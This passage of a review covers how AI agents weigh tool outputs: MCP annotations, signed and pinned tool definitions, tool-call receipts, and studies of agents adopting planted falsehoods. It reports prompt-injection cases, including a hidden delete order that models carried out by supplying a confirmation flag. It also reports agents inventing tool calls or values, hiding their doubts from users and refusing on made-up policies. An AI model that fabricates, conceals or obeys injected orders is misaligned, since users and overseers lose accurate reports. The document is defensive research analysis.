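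### Hints and contracts

The project's post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. According to the post, a proposal that is useful only when the annotation is true needs a contract, which belongs in the authorization system, the transport or the software that runs the tool. For the payment agent, a read-only label on the supplier registry is a hint. A database login without write permission is a contract, because an attempt to change an entry fails regardless of the label.

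A server may refuse to delete anything unless the call includes `confirm=true`, but this safeguard is not a contract, because the model writes the call and can supply the flag itself. Yao and colleagues tested this with a harmless request whose results contained a hidden order to delete a second note. When the hidden text did not mention the flag, models still set it and succeeded in 127 of 169 deletion attempts, because the server's refusal message had identified it.

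Even a true hint may leave out information the host needs. Suppose the payment tool's connection drops before it replies. The host can't determine whether the money was sent. If it repeats the call, it may pay twice. If it assumes success, the supplier may go unpaid, and if it requests a refund, it may get back money it never sent. A true `idempotentHint` makes the retry safe, but only the payment service can establish whether the first payment went through, for instance by answering a status query. Trofimov and Novikov catalogue eight problems of this kind and conclude that MCP's annotations cannot fully express any of the capabilities needed to rule them out.

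### The proposals since March 2026

Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026. Two were drafts. The first, written by people from GitHub and OpenAI, was for trust and sensitivity labels, and the second was for a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The remaining three, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, were at an earlier stage.

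None of them appears to have reached the July 2026 specification, since Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no new behavioural annotation. The interest group formed to review them can only make recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists the first two as drafts still under discussion, along with proposals for checks before a call and for stating which models suit a tool. It omits the three early proposals. In August, the Model Context Protocol project left annotations out of its five priority areas, which get maintainers' review time first. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives March 30, 2027 as the due date for the next specification, so new core annotations are unlikely before then. New annotations would not solve the problem of trust, since a dishonest provider could fill them in as falsely as the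 existing ones.

The July specification did add two rules that make unexpected changes to a tool list easier to notice, provided the server obeys them. A server must not vary its list from one connection to the next, although it may still show different tools to callers with different credentials. It should also return the list in a stable order.

The specification also removed sessions, so a server that needs to keep information between calls now gives the model a string, called a handle, to pass back. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) warns that an attacker who reads or plants a handle through prompt injection could use it as a credential. The specification tells servers that authenticate their callers to check permissions on every call, because knowing a handle should not give a caller any authority.

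### Pinning an approved description

Pinning lets a host detect a rug pull, in which a tool's description changes after approval. It relies on a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint.

When the company approves a tool, the host puts the tool's definition in a standard form and stores a hash of it. The host computes the hash again each time it fetches the tool list. If the hashes differ, it withholds the tool from the model and shows a person what changed. The hash should cover the name, description, input format and annotations, because an attacker can put a request for extra data in any of them. The host should also compute the stored hash from the list it retrieves with the agent's own credentials, since a reviewer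 with other credentials may see different tools.

A match proves that the definition is the one the company approved, but it doesn't show who wrote the definition, whether it was true, or whether the code behind it has changed. Pinning the definition would therefore have missed the change to postmark-mcp. If the server runs on the company's own machine, the company can pin the program too. With a remote server, the company sees only what the server sends.

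Pinning also blocks legitimate updates until somebody reviews them. A provider that corrects an outdated description triggers the same alarm as an attacker who tampers with one, and a user who sees such alarms every week may start approving them without reading them.

### Signed definitions

A digital signature shows who approved a text. The tool's provider holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The provider uses the private key to compute a signature from the tool's definition, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the definition. Changing a single character of the definition makes the check fail.

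*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes adding such signatures to MCP, along with signed messages, verified agent identities and protection against the replay of old messages. The design wraps existing MCP messages without changing the core protocol. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that standardises internet protocols. When Sharif first submitted it in March 2026, it was an individual proposal with no formal standing. An update appeared in August.

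A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text. It identifies the provider only if the company knows whose key it is and nobody has stolen the key. It does not prove that the provider is honest or that the tool works as described.

A pin catches some changes that a signature misses. If an intruder on the network alters a description, both checks fail. If the provider replaces a harmless description with a harmful one, it can sign the new text, so only the pin check fails. A host that accepts any update with a valid signature therefore has no defence against this attack, known as a rug pull. A host that uses both checks can reject a change without a valid signature and ask a person about a signed one.

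### Registries with verified publishers

A company still has to find out whose key it has. A software registry, which is a public catalogue of servers, can help by verifying publishers. For example, it can ask a publisher to log in to a known account or to place a code on a website that only its owner can edit. The registry then ties the publisher's listings to that account or web address.

A verified listing proves that whoever published it controlled a particular account or address at the time. This is better evidence than the name a server gives itself. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that those names may not be unique and that hosts should not rely on them to tell servers apart. A user who knew to check the publisher of postmark-mcp this way could have seen that it was not Postmark.

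Verification doesn't establish the quality of the tools unless the registry also reviews them. Yao and colleagues sampled servers from MCP's official registry and estimated that 90% of their destructive tools had no confirmation step of their own. Many developers expect the host to handle confirmation, so the omission isn't a sign of dishonesty, but it does show that a company can learn little from a listing about what will happen when an agent calls the tool.

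### Receipts for tool calls

A receipt records a tool call after it happens, whereas pins, signatures and listings concern the tool before the agent uses it. Receipts can reveal that an agent reported a search it never ran, or that a sub-agent wrote "I have confirmed that the account is correct" without querying anything.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that issues receipts for tool calls. The model requests a call, but the surrounding software carries it out and writes the receipt. Each receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, the number of results, and key facts such as senders or prices. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model cannot access, so the model cannot forge a receipt for a call that didn't happen.

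The model then writes its answer and labels each factual claim by its source. Basu took the categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which distinguishes perception, inference, comparison and testimony, and from later thinkers who added knowledge from absence. The software checks each kind of claim differently:

- For a claim taken directly from a tool, it finds the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the stated numbers and facts.
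- For an inference, it checks that the premises appear in a receipt. If the agent writes that Alice seems stressed, there must at least be emails from Alice.
- For a claim that nothing was found, it checks that the tool returned no results.
- For outside testimony, such as a forecast credited to Reuters, it checks that the agent fetched the source.

It marks claims with no evidence as ungrounded. The user sees the answer with a trust level attached, from "Fully Verified" down to "Ungrounded".

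In the formula Basu gives, the signature covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Altering the recorded number of results would therefore not invalidate it, although Basu writes that it would. An auditor who doubts the recorded count or facts would need to work them out again from the original output, if the host has kept it. The system also uses the same secret key to sign and check receipts. The host can rely on its own receipts, but it could have forged them, so they prove little to a supplier or a court. A server that signed its replies with a private key would give outsiders better evidence of what it had sent.

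### How well receipts caught false claims

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated agent responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Two thirds contained a deliberately inserted falsehood, in equal numbers of six types. The table compares NabaOS with the best of the alternatives, a small classifier that judges the response by features such as word probabilities:

| Inserted falsehood | Caught by NabaOS | Caught by the classifier |
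|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| Nothing found, when there were results | 91.3% | 60% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% | 71% |
| An inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% | 72% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% | 58% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses, compared with 10% for the classifier, and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91% for NabaOS, but the six rates above average about 87%. Receipts still clearly did better in the comparison. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging differences caught 45% of the falsehoods and took several extra seconds.

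These results come from falsehoods that Basu inserted, and real ones may be subtler. An agent could quote a tool's figures accurately but describe them misleadingly, which a receipt may not reveal. The system also relies partly on the model to label its responses correctly. Between 85% and 92% of responses included the requested labels, depending on the model, and a model that consistently labelled its guesses as tool output could defeat the check on inferences.

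Claims marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time. In most of the exceptions, the tool itself had returned wrong data, so the figure depends on the reliability of the simulated tools as well as on the receipts. With a hostile tool, every "Fully Verified" claim could be false. Basu acknowledges that an attacker who controls a tool could get misinformation approved.

A receipt would prove that the payment agent read the email and that the email contained the new account number, but not that the supplier wrote it. If the connection drops before the reply to a payment call, a receipt proves that the host made the call and received nothing back, but not whether the payment went through.

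The July specification also standardised trace identifiers. According to the Model Context Protocol project's announcement of the release candidate, these can be used to follow a call through the server to whatever systems the server contacts next. A trace can show more of a call's path than the host's receipt does, but each system reports its own part, so a dishonest server could leave out an important step.

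### A valid signature on a false description

Suppose the company adds a tool described as checking with a supplier's bank whether an account belongs to that supplier. The provider is honest and planned to build this feature, but so far the code only tests the account number's check digits. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) warns developers against claiming features they have not yet implemented.

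The provider signs the description with a valid signature, and the software registry has verified the provider's web address. The company pins the text, which never changes. The tool is correctly marked read-only. When the thief's email arrives, the agent submits the new account number and the tool returns "confirmed", because the thief's number has correct check digits. The receipt accurately records all of this, and if the agent reports that the tool confirmed the account, the claim matches the receipt.

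The agent uses the wrong likelihood ratio. The tool tests only check digits, and a thief's working account passes that test as readily as a supplier's. The true ratio is therefore 1, the probability stays at 0.90, and paying has an expected loss of 4,820. If the tool really asked the bank, it might confirm 98% of genuine accounts and 1% of false ones, a ratio of 98. That would raise the probability to 0.9989, above the payment threshold of 0.996, and the agent would pay if nobody could telephone the supplier.

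The signature still lets the company show that the provider made the claim, which may help it recover the money. This is close to what philosophers of the assurance view mean by giving one's word. To find out beforehand whether the claim is true, the company has to test the tool. It could submit one of its own account numbers under a supplier's name. A tool that asked the bank would reject the number because the owner is wrong, but this one would confirm it because the check digits are correct. A dishonest provider might recognise the company's account and answer correctly that once, so the company would do better to borrow a number that the provider has no reason to expect.

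## How often agents accept false tool results

Signatures and receipts don't stop a tool from returning a false result, so the agent has to notice the error itself. Researchers measure how often agents do this by planting false statements in tool results and checking whether they appear in the final answer.

### Conflicts between memory and context

In the earliest experiments, which did not involve agents, a model answered a question with a document in its prompt that contradicted what it had learned in training. The first results were mixed. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) cites a 2021 study in which models answered from memory even after researchers had altered the facts in the text, and a 2023 study in which the framing of the text determined whether models followed it or their memory.

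Wu, Wu and Zou assembled 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answers by varying amounts, so that a drug dose, for example, ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. The study's headline figure of "over 60%" holds for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 but not for the other four models.

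Models accepted small errors more readily than large ones. For an antipsychotic drug with a maximum daily dose of 30 mg, GPT-4o accepted an altered figure of 45 mg but not one of 300 mg. Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in the answer they gave without it. For each 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to that answer, the rate fell by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. Bayes' rule would predict both patterns, but not their strength.

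The researchers used the second pattern to build a correction that kept the model's original answer whenever the model had been relatively more confident without the document than with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a wrong document fell by about two thirds, but errors from ignoring a correct one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Any method that makes a model more sceptical risks making it reject more correct information as well.

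These models are now old, and they could only read what the researchers gave them. An agent chooses its own queries and can search again, so it has a better chance of catching an error.

### Three falsified tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026), Yang, Song and colleagues tested whether agents use that chance. They gave 14 models three tasks, each with a different tool, and falsified the tools' results.

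For web search, the agents answered 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a collection that records how quickly each answer changes. They wrote their own queries, and each call returned up to five real results, but a second model rewrote these to support a false answer before the agents saw them. When asked who Germany's chancellor is, for example, the agents could see a false answer that was plausible (the former chancellor Olaf Scholz), unrelated ("11") or an invented name ("Teslan Fengrave").

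In the sub-agent test, each request was for summaries of three documents from a pool of 45 papers and novels. The sub-agent returned five sentences on each document, in which the researchers had replaced one main claim with a false one. One false summary described the Transformer, the design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention. In a second version, the researchers kept the true claims and added a false one.

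In the code executor test, the agents wrote programs to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied every number in a program's output by a hidden factor. This changed the number's size by up to a factor of two in the plausible version and up to about 100 in the cruder one. In half the problems, it also reversed the sign.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which an agent repeats the false content in its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool, which here meant in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages across the 14 models:

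| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption, plausible falsehood | Override, plausible falsehood | Adoption, other falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated), 36.9% (invented) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (large error) |

No model resisted false outputs from all three tools. Muse-Glimmer-30B accepted only 4.9% of the plausible false outputs from the code tool but 67.7% of those from the search tool. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, yet it gave up its correct answer on 60.2% of the problems it could solve.

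The average for code combines two very different rates. Agents adopted 56.3% of the plausible false outputs when the sign was right, but only 14.7% when it was reversed. Agents also accepted invented names more often than unrelated answers, perhaps because an invented name is at least the right type of answer.

The researchers also ran a smaller search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, with 90 questions and one attempt at each. The four models adopted plausible falsehoods in 49% to 59% of cases and had override rates of 33% to 40%. Ninety questions are too few to rank the models, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from about 14% to 55%. All four did better than the average of the original 14 models, but one of those 14, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an override rate of only 21.3% on the full set.

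Harder tasks did not make agents more careful. When a problem required looking up a fact and then calculating with it, six models got over 98% right with accurate tools and between 20% and 26% when both tools returned plausible falsehoods. On questions about long texts, models gave up correct answers 91.9% of the time when a sub-agent gave them a false report of what it had read. That last figure overstates the problem, because the multiple-choice questions had four options and the models got only 40% right without a report, so many of the answers they gave up were probably lucky guesses.

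### When following the tool is right

Agents use tools because their memory is unreliable, so a high adoption rate is not in itself a fault. With genuine search results, six of the models answered 94.2% of the questions correctly on average, compared with about 53% from memory. A model that believed every search result, and answered wrongly whenever the result was false, would still do better than one that never searched, as long as fewer than about 44% of its searches returned falsehoods. The equivalent figure for the code executor is about 14%, and a working executor makes far fewer errors than that.

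The override rate is a better sign of excess trust, because it measures how often a model had the right answer and gave it up. But giving up a remembered answer can be reasonable. A model that learned a chancellor's name in training cannot tell whether there has been an election since, so it should usually believe a search that names somebody else. It has much less reason to accept a result that contradicts its memory of a fact that cannot change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading false results.

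Across the 14 models, memory was overridden on 56.1% of fast-changing facts and 53.9% of permanent ones, so as a group the models barely made this distinction. The two Gemini models did, sensibly, override their memory much more often on fast-changing facts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, did so on 48.1% of fast-changing facts and 20.8% of permanent ones. GPT-OSS-20B overrode its memory more often on permanent facts (80.6%) than on fast-changing ones (50.0%).

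The search test was also harsher than ordinary searching because the researchers rewrote every relevant result. Several websites could agree on the same false answer, and a new search would return it again. Even a sensible agent that was moderately confident in its memory would sometimes accept an answer with that much agreement behind it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* found that later good evidence could correct a misled agent, but agents in this test had no way to find any.

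The agents had less excuse for trusting the code executor, because the same hidden factor applied to every number in a problem. An agent that asked it to compute 1 + 1 would have seen at once that something was wrong.

Agents may accept naturally occurring tool errors less often than planted ones. *ToolGate* (2026) examined tool calls by agents that interpret images. When the agent's first answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. This is a rough estimate because a model judged which outputs were wrong, and two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the calls.

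The override rate doesn't apply to the payment agent, because no model has a supplier's new account number in memory. The closest case in Yang and colleagues' study is false claims about papers published after the models were trained. Agents adopted 55.4% of those claims, compared with 24.0% of false claims about older, well-known papers.

### Doubts that do not reach the user

Agents often seem to notice that something is wrong. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when the executor's output was false than when it was correct. Yang and colleagues also read six models' reasoning in cases where the final answer repeated a plausible falsehood. In the arithmetic task, the two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these cases, and wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64%, before giving the false value as their answer.

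There is less evidence for other models because OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of the reasoning, while Qwen's developer provides all of it. The GPT summaries rarely mentioned a conflict, but the full reasoning may have included doubts that the summaries left out. Of the 43 readable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite summaries from the search task, 27 mentioned a conflict, and none of the corresponding answers warned the user. "Conflict" here also covers remarks about formatting and rounding, so the Qwen figures probably overstate how often the reasoning included doubts about the value itself.

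The agents rarely told users about these doubts. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a falsehood included a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which included one in about half of its search answers that repeated a falsehood. Without that model, the rate is 1.5%. The lack of a warning may matter more to users than the agent's acceptance of the falsehood, because a user who is told that the search results contradict what the model learned in training can look the answer up.

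Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what agents tell users when a tool returns nothing usable. Under a typical system prompt, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, meaning that the model made up a value or declined by citing a policy or limitation that did not exist. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. When they added one sentence requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval was OK or had failed, dishonest responses fell to 0.87%. A required line about conflicting evidence might work the same way, but a false result is harder for a model to recognise than an empty one.

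### Tool calls and plain text

One possible reason a model repeats a value it has just disputed is that tool results carry special authority. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving six models the same plausible falsehoods through a tool call, in the user's message, or as background text in the prompt.

| Source of the falsehood | Adoption through a tool call | Adoption from the user | Adoption from background text |
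|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The way the text arrived made little difference for summaries, and search results were, if anything, more persuasive when presented as background text. The code figures are striking, but the conditions compared differed in more than packaging. The prompt for the code executor told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem, so some models may have thought their job was to report the output, even when they disagreed with it. When the user supplied the number, the model had no executor and more reason to do the calculation itself. The researchers did not separate these explanations.

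Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tried to separate the effect of a claim's format from that of its content, using one model, Claude Opus 5. The model had to give the colour code assigned to an item or abstain, and a record somewhere in the conversation gave a false code. The model adopted the false code in 14 of 24 trials when the record was a tool result, but never when the same claim was in one of its own earlier messages. In a repeat four days later, it adopted the code in 7 of 24 trials with the tool result and none of 24 with the earlier message.

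Bronder's next experiment undermined this apparent evidence that tool results carry authority. This time the user announced two records in advance, a tool result and a piece of plain text, and told the model to inspect both. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the plain text. The user's announcement seems to have mattered more than where the code appeared. The model also had no evidence that the code was false, so Bronder accepts that adopting it may have been a competent way to do the task.

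In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a reliable tool for checking the code. The model used it in all 144 conversations and never gave a false answer. Few real checks are free and always right, as this one was, but the result shows that the model did not keep relying on the record once it had another way to check.

### Instructions and labels

The cheapest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Yang and colleagues wrote three instructions. "Compare" told the agent to weigh the result against its own knowledge and the constraints of the task. "Verify" told it to run one substantively different check if the result conflicted with what it knew. "Disclose" told it to state any competing claims in its answer and explain its choice. The table gives averages for six models, with the adoption rate for plausible falsehoods first and accuracy with honest results in brackets:

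| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Disclose | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

The researchers recommend "verify", which lowered adoption of false results for every tool with almost no loss of accuracy, though it requires extra calls. The experiment may understate its effect on search, because every follow-up search returned the same falsehood. With real search results, a second query would sometimes find the truth.

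The "Compare" instruction lowered adoption of false results most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made some agents distrust good results. In search, nearly all the lost accuracy came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. It also encountered false results on far fewer questions than before, so it had probably begun to answer from memory instead of searching. The other five models' accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that developers should test such an instruction on their own model before using it.

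Other reversals don't appear in the averages. "Verify" cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false code output from 60.4% to 31.3%, but it made Qwen3-30B repeat more of the sub-agent's false claims. "Disclose" raised Muse-Glimmer-30B's adoption of those claims from 49.9% to 61.5%.

A tool's provider can also attach a label to each result. In the search task, the researchers added either a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X) or a reliability rating, and told the agent to consider it. Adoption was 70.3% with a "low" rating and 74.9% with a "high" one. The source made even less difference, at 72.2% for Reuters and 72.0% for Reddit. The researchers found no reliable effect when they added the labels without this instruction.

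An agent that took a "low" rating seriously should have fallen back on its memory far more often than this. But agents may not have believed the labels, because the results still showed their original web domains, and an agent could see that a page labelled "Reddit" came from elsewhere. The researchers tested labels only on false results, so it is unknown whether a "low" rating would also lead agents to discard true ones.

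In one version of Bronder's experiment, the tool result came with ten extra fields, including one that marked it as unchecked. Claude Opus 5 still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials. When the code was correct, it gave the right answer in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields. The samples are small, and any of the ten fields could have caused the drop.

### Training and steering

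Yang and colleagues then tried to change the models themselves. Some developers train models to rank instructions by source, but this training was about whether a result is true. They applied four recipes to three open models, Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate 194 successful runs with honest results.
- A second version of supervised fine-tuning added 64 runs in which a model had resisted a falsehood.
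- Direct preference optimization showed the model pairs of responses to the same false result and trained it to prefer the one that resisted.
- Group relative policy optimization had the model try each question several times and rewarded correct answers, whether the results were honest or false.

Neither version of fine-tuning worked reliably. Both reduced all three models' accuracy when tool results were honest, and GPT-OSS-20B became more credulous. After the first version, its adoption rate rose by 12 percentage points and its accuracy fell by 11. Imitating successful runs with honest results may teach a model that trusting the tool works, but adding examples of resisting false results did not reliably fix the problem.

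Preference training lowered adoption of false results in all three models, but by only 1 to 5 points. Rewarding correct answers kept accuracy steady and lowered adoption only in Qwen3-30B. The researchers also trained the smaller Gemma-4-12B to match a teacher model's output. It then adopted slightly more falsehoods, and its accuracy when tool results were correct fell from 93.1% to between 59% and 73%.

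These experiments used only a few hundred examples each, and a developer could use far more. They show that the standard training methods don't fix the problem with that little data, but they are weak evidence about what large-scale training could do.

The researchers also tested whether a model's internal state differs when it accepts a false output rather than a correct one. After the first output from the code executor, they recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its next word, and trained a simple classifier on them to tell the two cases apart. The classifier scored at least 0.993 for all three models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contained information that separated false outputs from correct ones, even when the models went on to repeat the false ones. Part of this signal may only reflect how unusual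 the numbers were, since the false outputs included huge errors and reversed signs.

The researchers used this information to try to steer the model. They averaged the difference between its activations for false and correct outputs, then added a multiple of that average to its activations while it wrote its answer. With weak steering, Qwen3-30B's adoption rate on 100 new problems fell from 58% to 45%, and it still solved every problem when the output was correct. But its accuracy with false outputs rose only from 23% to 29%, because it often replaced the false answer with another wrong one. With the strongest steering, its accuracy with correct outputs fell to 10%.

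In Gemma-4-31B, the gentle push instead cut accuracy with false outputs from 17% to 7%, while a push in the opposite direction raised it to as much as 36%. The direction the researchers found therefore does not control distrust the same way in every model, so a developer would have to tune it for each one.

### Cues about the source

A careful reader also asks who is making a claim and why. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared how models learn from self-interested speakers with how a rational listener would. According to Chu and Huang, models can allow for a speaker's motives in controlled tasks, but do so less consistently with realistic advertisements, and improve when something draws attention to the motive. People may be better at this. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research suggesting that people come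 close to an ideal Bayesian listener when deciding how far to follow an adviser. A thief's email does not draw attention to the thief's motive, so the payment agent would have to consider it unprompted.

Chu and Huang describe a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues in which both people and language models trusted identical content more when it was labeled as written by a human rather than an AI.

Well-known names have a stronger effect. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories, papers or products that differed only in the named source, and asked which was better. Many models, especially the larger ones, had strong preferences. Some preferences were sensible, such as choosing papers credited to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on medical topics but only 19% on computer vision. Others made no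 sense, such as treating a newspaper's age differently when it was given as a founding date instead of a number of years, or, in some models, preferring sources with fewer followers. Instructions to ignore the source had little effect.

These preferences can outweigh the content. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), 12 models searched the real web for products, hotels and papers. The study compared items at the same position in the results, where one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, agents that chose just one of the two picked the worse one a median of 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, they did so 2% of the time. The site's name was part of the cause, since the same items did better under a favoured site's name.

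A preference for a site could still be reasonable if the site indicates something that the search result leaves out, such as whether a shop delivers on time. Song and colleagues found that supplying missing information weakened the preference, which fits this explanation. A prompt that warned against preconceptions also weakened it, whereas Khan and colleagues' instructions failed. The studies used different models and tasks, and a warning may work better when the agent has real differences between items to consider.

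The difference in tasks probably explains why site names swayed these agents so much when the labels in Yang and colleagues' test hardly mattered. An agent choosing between two hotels can use the site's name to break a tie, but the falsified searches often returned no rival answer to prefer. Source cues may therefore help an agent choose between conflicting reports without making it any better at rejecting a single false one.

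Strong preferences for particular sources also make models vulnerable to impersonation. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons under its full name but only 53% under its social media handle, so its preference depended partly on the form of the name. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this with deceptive names.

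## Training and instructing models to weigh sources

Training on a few hundred examples did little to make the models in Yang and colleagues' study resist false results. Developers have put more work into teaching models whose instructions to follow, using a ranking of sources known as the instruction hierarchy. Some also publish rules for how their models should treat tool output. Most of this work concerns authority and has little to do with whether a tool's output is true. Recent experiments that reward models for stating their confidence accurately are more relevant to that question.

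### The instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instructions a model should obey when they conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the usual version, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank tool output. The rule covers jailbreaks, in which a user tries to override the safety rules in the system message, and prompt injections, in which a tool's output contains text meant to override the user's instructions.

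Later work differs on what the lowest rank means. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes tool output as something a model should follow when it doesn't conflict with a higher instruction. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has five levels and gives the lowest, which contains tool output and other outside data, no power to instruct. The difference matters if the supplier's email tells the payment agent not to contact the old office. That order doesn't conflict with the user's request to pay the week's invoices, so an agent following the first approach would obey it and lose its best check. An agent following the second would treat the order only as evidence about the sender.

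A ranking of messages also doesn't determine which parts of a message are instructions. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a system message forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and the agent then fetches an email. Depending on the context, the same email is either just something to read or an implied order to share the details, which the agent should refuse.

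Role labels are also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* criticises methods that rely on a few labels fixed during training. The finance department's registry and a stranger's email both reach the payment agent as tool output, so the hierarchy gives it no reason to treat them differently.

### How developers build the training data

To teach the hierarchy, developers need many conversations in which each piece of text has a known rank. The five-level study builds them from two public collections of instructions with model answers, Alpaca Cleaned and Dolly 15K. It removes duplicates and instructions shorter than 5 words or longer than 500, then puts the rest at the user level. About 40% of the entries also have a passage to work on, such as a Wikipedia extract, which the study puts at the lowest level, as if a tool had fetched it. The developer's system prompt includes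 a persona that matches the type of task.

Training on the entries with passages is useful because a model that ignored everything at the lowest level couldn't answer questions about a passage. But the passages are ordinary reference text, and the expected answer normally relies on them, so on questions of fact these examples reward the model only for accepting what the passage says.

Developers also need training examples in which instructions conflict. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) labels such conflicts, records which role has authority over which, and gives these examples extra weight in training. In one example, the system message tells the model to identify the language of the user's message, and the user asks in English for a summary, so the right answer is "English". The paper also varies how firmly the system and user instructions are worded. For instance, one version of the system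 message includes a warning not to be affected by other instructions, and another omits it.

The five-level study trains its model on pairs of better and worse responses, using a weighted form of direct preference optimization. For the supplier's email, the better response might report that the sender asks the company not to call the old office, while the worse one might promise not to call.

A developer can instead let the model write its own responses and reward those that follow the higher-ranking rule. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset for advanced models, includes a case where a system message contains a secret four-digit PIN and an attacker's text imitates system instructions, using invented priority numbers that supposedly outrank the original. A program can score each response by checking whether it contains the PIN, so nobody has to judge whether the model behaved well.

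### Harmless text that looks like an order

A model that refused to answer anything would pass the PIN test every time. If developers reward only resistance, the model may learn to treat any command in a tool's output as an attack. Many harmless texts contain commands, including recipes, manuals and most office email. When a supplier writes "please return the signed form by Friday" and the user asks for a summary, the agent should summarise the email and include that request.

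Developers can try to prevent attacks by writing better system prompts, but this may only make the model more cautious about everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that system prompts changed how readily a model refuses (response bias) more than how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability). Some of the study's prompts concerned an instruction hierarchy. The vaguest told the model to respect the hierarchy, more explicit ones specified that system instructions come before developer and user instructions, and the longest added what to do if the model could not resolve a conflict, such as asking for clarification.

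Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such judgements, measures discriminability as

d′ = z(share of attacks refused) − z(share of harmless texts refused)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose a model refuses 60% of malicious passages and 5% of harmless ones that look like orders. A stricter prompt raises these figures to 81% and 15%. The model seems much safer, but d′ is about 1.9 in both cases, so it has become no better at telling the two apart. If one passage in a thousand is malicious, the stricter prompt stops about one more attack in every 5,000 passages, at the cost of refusing about 500 more harmless ones.

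The same trade-off may appear between versions of a model. In the safety tests reported in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Both results concern requests from users, so they are only indirect evidence of how models treat orders in tool output.

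### What OpenAI tells its models about tool output

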